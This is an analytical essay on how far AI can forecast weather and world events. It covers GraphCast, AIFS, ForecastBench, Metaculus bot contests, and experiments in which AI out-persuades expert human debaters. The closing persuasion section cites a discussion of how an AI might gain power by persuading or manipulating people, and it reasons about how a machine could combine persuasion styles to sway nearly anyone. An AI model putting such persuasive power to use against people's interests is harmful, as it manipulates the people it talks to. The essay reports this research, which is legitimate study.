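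Vonich and Hakim call their result an existence proof of starting states that lead to accurate long forecasts, but they found those states using the weather that followed. They say that finding such states in real time remains an open problem. A working example of month-ahead forecasting would have to use only information available a month ahead.

The result bears on Lorenz's argument. The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used divides the world into cells about 110 km wide, so it can't represent a thunderstorm. If errors at that scale always spoil the large-scale forecast within two weeks, GraphCast should not have stayed close to the real weather for 27 days from any starting state. They conclude that small-scale errors may affect the large scale only weakly.

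Another explanation is that the procedure steered GraphCast toward the real weather. GraphCast is itself chaotic, and small differences between two runs double about once a day, so tiny changes at the start can greatly alter its forecast by the third week. A procedure with access to the real weather can choose changes that make up for the missing thunderstorms. However, the two starting snapshots contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to match, so the procedure couldn't simply store the answer in them. Still, weather changes gradually between snapshots, which makes the match less impressive than the percentage suggests. Aiming the same procedure at a false future, such as ten days of real weather followed by a gradual change to the weather of another year, would be a good test. If GraphCast could match that almost as well, the 27.5 days would be a measure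 of how easy it is to steer.

### Correcting the weather or correcting the model

The adjusted starting states could be closer to the true state of the atmosphere than ERA5 is, or they could offset GraphCast's own faults. To test this, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, from all 732 states. Its improvement was largest at day four, when its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. The results from this larger sample overturned the pair's earlier suggestion that model faults hardly mattered, which they had based on similar gains in both models for a single heatwave in 2021.

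Still, 21% may understate how much of the correction was genuine. Pangu-Weather could use only one of the two snapshots and has no inputs for rainfall or vertical wind, and Vonich and Hakim had to interpolate to its finer grid.

The average adjustment also makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon data independently suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced errors by only 1–2%. Most of the benefit came from changes specific to each date, and for temperature and wind, these changes lost most of their resemblance within a day or two. Forecasters therefore couldn't reuse last week's correction for today's forecast.

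Vonich and Hakim also consider whether they had produced *adversarial examples*, inputs with subtle changes that make a neural network give a chosen or wrong answer. They argue that adversarial attacks try to increase a network's error, while they reduced it. This argument is weak, because an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer also works by reducing the distance to a target. The physical pattern in the adjustments and their partial success in Pangu-Weather are better evidence that the adjustments are not adversarial.

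Even a correct method for finding these starting states would have to be extremely precise, because an error that doubles every day grows about a millionfold in twenty days.

### Do AI models have a butterfly effect?

GraphCast can be evidence about how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted only if errors grow in it as they do in the atmosphere. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that errors in Pangu-Weather don't grow this way. Very small errors grow extremely fast at first in a physics-based model, but in Pangu-Weather they grew at the same moderate rate as larger errors. Vonich and Hakim found much the same in GraphCast, but suggest that the atmosphere may behave this way at large scales.

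In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a more convincing explanation, that the training data leave out small and fast processes. They tested it on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small disturbances. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different amounts of this information. Networks trained on all of it developed rapid error growth like the butterfly effect. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, did not, and errors grew about eight times more slowly in it than in the system itself. Yet this network predicted the slow variables better, with errors about seven times smaller.

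Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours, showed a similar pattern. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. With 1-hour steps, small errors grew rapidly and the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop may occur because the 1-hour network runs 24 times as often, so more of its own mistakes accumulate. The simple system is better evidence because its true rate of error growth is known.

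Slow error growth in GraphCast is little evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. The slow growth may even help explain why AI models forecast so well, because they learn the average effect of small disturbances without having to track each one.

Newer AI models that produce ensembles are somewhat more realistic. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four, errors correctly spread from smaller to larger scales over five days. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with machine learning, failed most clearly. At scales of about 400 km, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the physics model's variation, and the gap should have closed quickly but did not. The other three began with close to the maximum possible variation at that scale, so the test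 couldn't show whether they would reproduce the rapid early growth. The test also used only forecasts that began on one day in June 2021.

The success of AI at shorter range is a reason not to trust theoretical limits too readily. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next, and neural networks don't need such a close match. Lorenz's argument is about the atmosphere, so unlike that estimate, it applies to every forecasting method.

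### What AI has added in real time

ECMWF has run an AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, IFS, since February 2025. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of IFS in the medium range, which extends to about 15 days. For rain and snow, an AIFS forecast is about as good as an IFS forecast made half a day to a day later. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, but tends to make the storms too weak. Its grid is coarser, at 31 km compared with 9 km for IFS, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail.

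The US weather agency NOAA has had similar results. Its AI ensemble, introduced in December 2025, extends forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that combining 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones works better than either set alone, which suggests that the two kinds of model have partly different errors.

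A second version of AIFS went into operation in May 2026. ECMWF reports a three-day gain over the first version, but only in the stratosphere, far above the weather people experience.

These gains are not directly comparable with Vonich and Hakim's 27.5 days. For example, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, count the days until anomaly correlation falls below 0.8, a stricter standard than 0.6. But the difference in standards is far too small to explain the gap between one extra day and two extra weeks.

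### Weeks three and four

News reports about "month-ahead forecasts" can refer to three different tasks:

| Forecast | Example | Main source of skill | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily weather | Rain in Paris on 4 January | The present state of the atmosphere | Large-scale patterns useful for about 10 days |
| Weekly average | A warmer week than usual, 19 to 25 days ahead | Slow changes in the tropics, stratosphere, oceans and soil | Slightly better than the long-run average |
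| Seasonal outlook | A warmer summer than usual | Sea-surface temperatures, especially El Niño and La Niña | Modest in 2025, when the tropical Pacific was near normal |

Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) score weekly averages in *AIFS-SUBS* because day-to-day changes are large compared with the part they can predict. One slow influence on the weather is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of cloud and rain that moves eastward around the tropics over several weeks. Their AI model, a version of AIFS for six-week forecasts, usefully predicted the cloud part of this oscillation up to 33 days ahead, compared with 25 for the physics-based model. The test covered only five years and few independent cases. On most other measures, the two models were about equal after week two.

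The best real-time evidence comes from ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a competition that began in August 2025. Every week, teams submit forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall for days 19–25 and 26–32. For each place, they divide the past range of weekly values into five equally likely bands and give a probability for each. The score compares the error of these probabilities with the error of the long-run average, which gives every band 20%:

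skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the long-run average)

A skill score of 0 means a forecast is no better than the average, and 1 means it is perfect. If a forecaster gives the five temperature bands, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and those probabilities are exactly right, the skill score is about 0.08.

Scores of about this size have been good enough to win. MicroDuet, from a team led by Microsoft researchers, came first for every variable and both weeks in the autumn of 2025. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* that it scored 0.06 to 0.07 for rainfall, while the physics-based models of all six forecasting centres in the comparison scored below zero, even after standard corrections. MicroDuet uses machine learning to correct recurring errors in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.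 In November it also gave four weeks' warning of a mid-December cold spell in the eastern United States, which ECMWF's corrected forecast missed. That is one success among many weekly forecasts, so the average scores are better evidence.

AI models that work without a physics-based forecast have done less well. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first two seasons, the best of them showed limited significant improvement over ECMWF's physics model except for rainfall. Five models beat the long-run average in both weeks in the autumn, and seven did in the winter. ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026) lists 18 teams that submitted enough winter forecasts for an overall score, and only seven of them beat the average.

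ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) finds that much of the continued rise in the number of successful models during 2026 came from new entrants, while the number of established models that beat the average stayed fairly steady. The rise is therefore weaker evidence of rapid progress than it seems, because when more models enter, more will also beat the average by luck. Scores were especially high during recent heatwaves and the current disturbance in the tropical Pacific, so they may fall when conditions return to normal.

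### What to expect of day 30

Forecasters may already be able to beat the long-run average for a particular day a month ahead, if only by a tiny margin. If a forecaster can slightly improve the odds for days 26–32 as a group, applying those odds to day 30 should be enough. But that margin would be too small to plan around, so a more useful question is whether forecasts can reach an anomaly correlation of at least 0.6 on individual days.

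No real-time system has come close to that at day 30. A reasonable estimate is a 5–10% chance that it is possible at all, and a 1–2% chance that anyone will do it by the end of 2030. These figures are judgements. They are low mainly because better AI can't supply missing measurements of the atmosphere. They are above zero because the limit comes from simulations, and because Vonich and Hakim have given some reason to doubt that small disturbances always spoil large-scale forecasts within two weeks. There is more reason for optimism about forecasts of weekly averages. Machine learning has already improved them, and Schloer and colleagues' model uses about 200 times less energy per forecast than the physics-based one, so forecasters could run much larger ensembles.

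If someone learned to find Vonich and Hakim's starting states without using data on later weather, ordinary forecasts would probably improve first. Their adjusted forecasts were about as accurate at day 15 as normal ones were at day 5. A fifth of that ten-day advantage would be two days, which is more than AI has added to operational forecasts of surface weather so far. If better starting states alone produced a gain of that size in both AI and physics-based models, that would be a good reason to raise the estimates.

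A stronger result would be a full year of forecasts, published in advance, whose anomaly correlation for single days 20 days ahead averaged above 0.6 outside the tropics. That would contradict the simulations that put the limit there at about 17 days, and would make useful forecasts 30 days ahead a serious possibility.

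## Contests in forecasting world events

Nobody can rerun an election or a coup the way meteorologists rerun a simulated atmosphere, so the best evidence about how well anyone can forecast world events comes from contests in which forecasters give probabilities and wait for the outcomes.

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction that such contests can test. They wrote that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are comparing AI with strong human opponents, especially teams with simple automated tools. They admit that the prediction is imprecise, because they don't know how much to allow for familiar human weaknesses such as poor *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70%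 of the events they call 70% likely happen.

Their reason is that trained humans are already close to the irreducible error, which leaves little room to improve. The *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, helps make this claim precise. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

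Let *r* be the probability that the best possible forecaster would give an event, using all the information available, and let *f* be someone's actual forecast. Then on average

Brier score = *r*(1 − *r*) + (*f* − *r*)²

If an event's true probability *r* is 70% and the forecast *f* is 60%, the expected squared error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The 0.21 is irreducible, and a better forecaster could remove only the 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that the removable part is already tiny for trained humans. Contests measure only the total, because nobody can observe *r* for an event that happens once.

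### ForecastBench

A *superforecaster* is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts of world events. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Computer programs write the "dataset questions" from templates and public statistics, such as share prices, interest rates and counts of armed clashes. The "market questions" come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and more often concern one-off events.

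In July 2026 the organisers announced, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. The p-value for its comparison with the superforecasters was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15. Cassi was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

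The human scores date from July 2024. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that AI systems which improve every few months are being compared with two-year-old human scores. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the research that made superforecasting famous found that teams do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* estimates that about eight people answered each question, under severe time pressure, whereas the company would use at least 16 for a basic client job. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these criticisms are fair. They matter especially for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams.

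The AI systems also answer different questions from the ones people answered in 2024, so the organisers have to adjust for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and describes its results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

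### Does anyone beat the market?

Good Judgment's other main objection is that an AI can do well on market questions by copying the forecasting site's price, which ForecastBench shows to each entrant. The price is a probability based on many people's forecasts. In an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

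In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of about 423,000 forecasts, Dominus (2026) checked how much entrants had added to the market's forecast. ForecastBench's data allow this comparison because it measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's Brier score. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017, scoring 0.083 to its 0.100. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 on its own set of questions.

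Most entrants did much worse. Of 527, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was demonstrably more accurate. In 527 tests, a few scores will be impressive by luck, so Dominus required stronger evidence than for a single test, and neither Cassi nor the superforecasters met that standard. But other people had picked out both before this analysis, and each beat the market when tested alone (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). This is moderate evidence that each has a small advantage.

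The test is also slightly harsh on entrants because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the price they saw was ten days older and a little less accurate. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 69 scored better than the older price would have if submitted unchanged, though some of those were probably lucky.

Copying the market price explains much of the performance of ordinary models. ForecastBench runs its own models with and without the price, and reports results on the Brier Index, a scale on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. These models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it exactly. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of their written explanations mention them.

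The best AI systems have nevertheless improved relative to the market. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment, the leading AI scored 75.8 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 80.3. By August the leading AI, Cassi, scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Their score fell because the pool of questions had become harder for the market, which alters the scale. The market price on the due date would have scored 76.3 in April and 72.3 in August. Relative to that price, the leading AI went from half a point behind to more than four points ahead, while the superforecasters stayed three to four points ahead.

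People can still beat markets on some questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket, based on forecasts for 16 US Senate races the day before the vote. The scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters would have led either way. However, the 16 races amount to fewer than 16 independent tests. The superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrat won all four, so one correct judgement about the national mood could account for much of the lead.

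The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with both the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI only matched the market, and its explanations relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but raising a forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. Even a perfect forecaster can add very little when market prices are already close to 0 or 100%, and about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of one or the other.

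### Live contests against professionals

Metaculus runs contests that avoid several of these problems. People and AI systems (usually called bots) answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the people's forecasts. In spring 2026 the questions ranged from Tesla's quarterly deliveries to the price of petrol. Each bot had an hour and a half for each question. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their records on its site, had three days and could read and discuss one another's forecasts.

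Metaculus picks the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median. It does the same for the professionals. It then compares the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 40% and the professionals 50%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season so far:

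| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is estimated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. In spring 2025, the bots typically gave the eventual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. A year later, they gave it about 99% as much. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, nor is the change between them.

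The first four seasons showed no improvement, so anyone extending that trend would have expected the professionals to win easily in 2026. Good Judgment was still citing the professionals' large lead in July, before Metaculus published the spring results.

Individual professionals kept an advantage over individual bots. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The professional team also had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly even. The bots scored better than the professionals on questions with a numerical answer and worse on the rest, although each group of questions was small. Adding weaker bots did not help, as a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.1.

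Good Judgment won't accept a win over these professionals as a win over superforecasters. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment argues that "superforecaster" refers to a particular team process with its own certification, and says that no leading AI company has accepted its open invitation to a contest. This distinction matters little for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because ten experienced people who discuss their forecasts are a team of trained humans in any ordinary sense.

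### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and bots compete as individuals on about 50 questions. In spring 2026, humans finished first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, and the best human had 621. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

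With so few questions and so many entrants, much of the order at the top is due to luck. A forecaster who makes bold forecasts on a few related questions may finish first or far down the rankings. The Cups are good evidence that the best bots are among the best human forecasters, but the team contests are a better measure of the gap between them.

De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in its success, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks human judgement matters less than he had believed, because people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Those documents were public, so the ceiling already accounted for them, but few human forecasters would have read them.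 If many questions have overlooked evidence of this kind, trained humans are further from the ceiling than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

### How much room is left?

Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, thinks AI may already be near the limit of how accurately world events can be forecast. He cites a 2010 study he wrote with Sharad Goel and others, in which markets predicted American football games only 3% better than a simple statistical model and film revenues only 6% better. Thousands of people bet money in these markets, so their small advantage may mean that there was little more to know.

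Scott Alexander replied in August 2026 on Astral Codex Ten, where he put the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. He points out that these percentages are reductions in the typical size of the error, which always look small in a sport whose organisers designed it to be unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts keep the teams evenly matched. Adding each team's win–loss record to a model that used only which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points. Switching from that model to the market gained another 0.4. By this measure, the market's extra information helped half as much as knowing how good the two teams were. The film model, similarly, already used the number of screens that would show each film and how often people had searched for it.

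Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated the point about evenly matched teams. In games between a winning team and a losing one, they found an error of 13.0 points for the best market and 13.5 for the win–loss model, so the market's advantage was still only about 4%. This is a good answer for football but a much weaker one for geopolitics, where Alexander calculates that Metaculus's professionals beat constant 50% forecasts by 0.13 on the Brier score, compared with 0.04 for the football markets. However, about two-thirds of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as "no", so someone who always said 33% would beat the constant 50% forecasts by about 0.03 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

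Alexander then uses three comparisons, which he calls anchors, to guess how far above the best humans the ceiling might be. He rates forecasters on a scale where an average person scores 0, Metaculus's professionals 35 and perfect foresight 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, between 40 and 50.

- If the best possible AI improves on the best humans by as much as the markets in Reeves's study improved on simple models, it reaches 56.
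- If it improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, it reaches 65.
- If human forecasters are as far from perfect as human chess players, it reaches 85. Alexander rounds the chess gap up from the 2.4-pawn handicap to three pawns. He takes this to be three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and he uses the difference between Samotsvety and the professionals as the equivalent in forecasting.

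He illustrates these scores with a hypothetical market that gives 50% to an event that does happen. The three ceilings would correspond, on average, to forecasts of 54%, 56% and 62%.

These gains are larger than they look, because each figure averages the times when the AI was right to raise the probability with the times when it was wrong to lower it. Suppose that a well-calibrated AI, faced with questions that the market puts at 50%, says 64% for half of them and 36% for the other half. Among the events that happen, it will have said 64% for 64% of them and 36% for the rest, and 0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 54%. An AI at Alexander's lowest ceiling would therefore typically disagree with the market by 14 points. The same calculation for all three gives:

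| Alexander's anchor | Average forecast if the event happens | Equivalent forecasts | Brier score (market: 0.25) | Metaculus points gained over the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models to markets | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 | 4 |
| Superforecasters to Samotsvety | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 | 6 |
| Humans to chess engines | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 | 12 |

A government deciding whether to evacuate an embassy would want to know whether the risk was 36% or 64%. If even the lowest anchor is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could be wrong in a way that matters for such decisions.

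The anchors are rough, as Alexander says. The chess anchor, for example, depends heavily on Samotsvety's rating. If the team scores 40, it is 5 points above the professionals and the ceiling is 40 + 3 × 5 = 55. If it scores 50, the ceiling is 50 + 3 × 15 = 95. There is also no particular reason to expect people to be as far from perfect at forecasting as they are at chess, where all the information is on the board.

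Alexander's better point may be that the limit on forecasting accuracy differs between questions. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might be able to predict with near certainty whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, but nobody could predict the winner of a football match between equal teams with that certainty, however much they understood.

### Predicting people's lives

Some of the strongest evidence for low ceilings comes from predictions about individuals. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades and eviction. For each of more than 4,000 families, the teams had thousands of survey answers collected between the child's birth and age nine. They could use any method, and many used machine learning. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass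 collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes the results.

The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the team's method.

This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's general view that cleverer analysis can't extract information that isn't in the data. It is less direct evidence about forecasting contests, because the teams had to predict six years ahead from a fixed set of survey answers, while a forecaster on Metaculus usually looks a few months ahead and can search for any public document. A few thousand families may also be too few to learn subtle patterns from, in which case the same survey of a million families would allow better predictions.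 The challenge showed that the methods of the time could do little with one dataset, but better methods could still predict more from the same data.

### Why parity fits both views

Suppose trained humans average a Brier score of 0.12 on some set of questions. If the irreducible error is 0.115, AI systems will improve until they reach about 0.12 and then almost stop. If it is 0.08, they will pass 0.12 and reach a much better score. In both cases, humans and AI have the same score for a period, and the contests of 2026 seem to have taken place during that period.

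The speed of the bots' improvement is some reason to expect them to keep improving. Chess programs didn't stop improving at the world champion's level, because that level had no special significance for a machine. But AI forecasters might stall near human level even if much better forecasts are possible, since they read the same news as people and often start from market prices set by people. A plateau would therefore be weaker evidence that forecasts can't get much better if most of the bots were copying human forecasts.

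A small lead for AI would also be hard to detect. The summer contest had a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so it could easily have missed the four-point advantage that corresponds to Alexander's lowest anchor. If the market is at 50% and the AI forecasts 64% or 36%, the expected lead would reach twice its standard error after about 190 questions. At the chess anchor, fewer than 60 would be enough. Questions on which people are already nearly certain would add little, so a contest to measure headroom should select uncertain ones.

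Even if the bots don't outscore the professionals, Metaculus could also test whether more accurate forecasts are possible by averaging the two teams' forecasts. If the teams have the same average score but disagree on individual questions, the averaged forecasts must score better than either team. Suppose the bots give the correct outcome 60% on one question and 40% on the next, and the professionals do the reverse. Averaging gives 50% both times, which beats either team by about 2 points per question on Metaculus's scale. Any such gain shows that the professionals' forecasts could have been more accurate.

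Averaging the two teams' forecasts would probably have helped only a little in the spring contest. The spread of the scores suggests that the average would have done about 0.4 points better than the midpoint between the teams' scores, which is not enough to match the professionals. The teams were evidently making very similar forecasts. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but both teams may also have missed the same evidence.

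A computer game allows a more direct measurement. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and count how often each outcome occurs to estimate *r*, which nobody can observe in real politics. They are using the game to study what would happen if one thing changed. The same replays could show how close people and AI systems come to the ceiling, at least in a world much simpler than the real one.

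Humans may have more room for improvement on those "what if" questions. In tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse at forecasting one event on the condition that another happened, and the experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought superforecasters were still ahead. But an AI can work through a thousand combinations of circumstances, and a person only a few. Parity on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how well either will eventually do on questions like how a new law would affect crime.

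The clearest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be bots leading a professional team by at least four points, averaged over three seasons of about 100 questions each. A reasonable estimate is a 60% chance that bots will achieve this by the end of 2028, and about a 15% chance that their lead will reach the 12 points of the chess anchor. These figures are judgements based mostly on the improvement since 2025 and the public evidence that people have no time to read. They would be higher if anyone had clearly beaten the market, and if the two teams in the spring contest had disagreed more.

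## Experiments on persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covered persuasion as well as forecasting. Persuasion is easier to test, because researchers can measure a change of mind within minutes instead of waiting for an election. But people use "superhuman persuasion" to mean at least three things: persuading better than the average person, beating the best human persuaders under the same conditions, or being able to get almost anyone to do almost anything.

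Good salespeople show that it is possible to be more persuasive than the average person, but no human could show that it is possible to be more persuasive than the best humans, so nothing had demonstrated this until a machine did it. Nobody has ever been able to get almost anyone to do almost anything. Cult leaders came closest, but they failed with many of the people they met, and they used more than words. A commenter in *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an online discussion of how an AI might gain power, points out that Charles Manson controlled his followers partly through drugs.

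### Combining the skills of the best persuaders

There is an argument that machines should be able to persuade people better than the best humans can, even though no machine has yet shown this is possible. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander lists people who were persuasive in different ways, including Bill Clinton for his charm, Otto von Bismarck for his cunning and Steve Jobs for his ability to inspire. Since humans have had each of these skills, a very capable machine could presumably learn all of them. If it also had unlimited patience and knew far more facts than any person, it would be more persuasive than any of these people without being better at any single skill.

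Alexander also doubts that human persuaders have reached a natural limit. If the laws of physics stopped anyone from running faster than 15 miles per hour, many athletes would reach that speed and none would stand out. Usain Bolt does stand out, which suggests that his speed reflects the size of the human population rather than a physical limit. Alexander thinks the same is true of Clinton's charisma.

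The argument from composition works only if the skills can be combined. A listener who notices both charm and cunning may trust neither. Alexander's answer is that a machine could vary its approach, since someone who would never have fallen for Steve Jobs would have fallen for somebody else. Suppose that there are 20 styles of persuasion and each works on 10% of people. If the styles work independently of one another, the share of people who would give in to at least one of them is

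1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

But if the same gullible people fall for every style, the share stays at 10%, however many styles the machine learns.

Sceptics expect something closer to 10%, because they think the limit comes from the listener. On this view, hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to, and a more skilled hypnotist would do little better with the rest. *Slightly super persuasion will do* describes a debate in San Francisco with one sceptic, who also argues that people and societies adapt to new tricks, whereas a computer stays vulnerable until someone repairs it. If the sceptics are right, all competent persuaders should get about the same results, and a machine should do no better than a human expert.

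### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data. They released the results in June and added a long-term follow-up in November.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation and then rated their agreement again. Software randomly assigned each participant to discuss the position with an AI model, discuss it with a human persuader, or discuss a neutral topic with an AI as a control. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

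The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and 19 professional canvassers. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could prepare in advance, and the best performers could win bonuses of £1,000.

In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI's effect was 5.9 points larger. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

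The human persuaders differed surprisingly little from one another, with a standard deviation in true effects of about 0.7 points within each group. The AI was about six points ahead of the debaters, more than eight times that standard deviation. By Alexander's reasoning about runners, such close bunching would suggest that the humans had reached a natural limit, but the AI's lead shows that the limit they shared was lower than the limit on how far a listener's mind could change.

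### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The researchers also tested a slower AI, whose messages had to match the debaters' in average length and delay.

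| Persuader | Average message | Average delay | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 words | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 words | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 words | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 words | under 1 second | – |

The coached debaters and the slowed AI tied. Uncoached debaters had been 6.0 points behind the unrestricted AI, so the slowed AI might still have beaten them by about two points, although the uncoached debaters and the slowed AI took part in different experiments.

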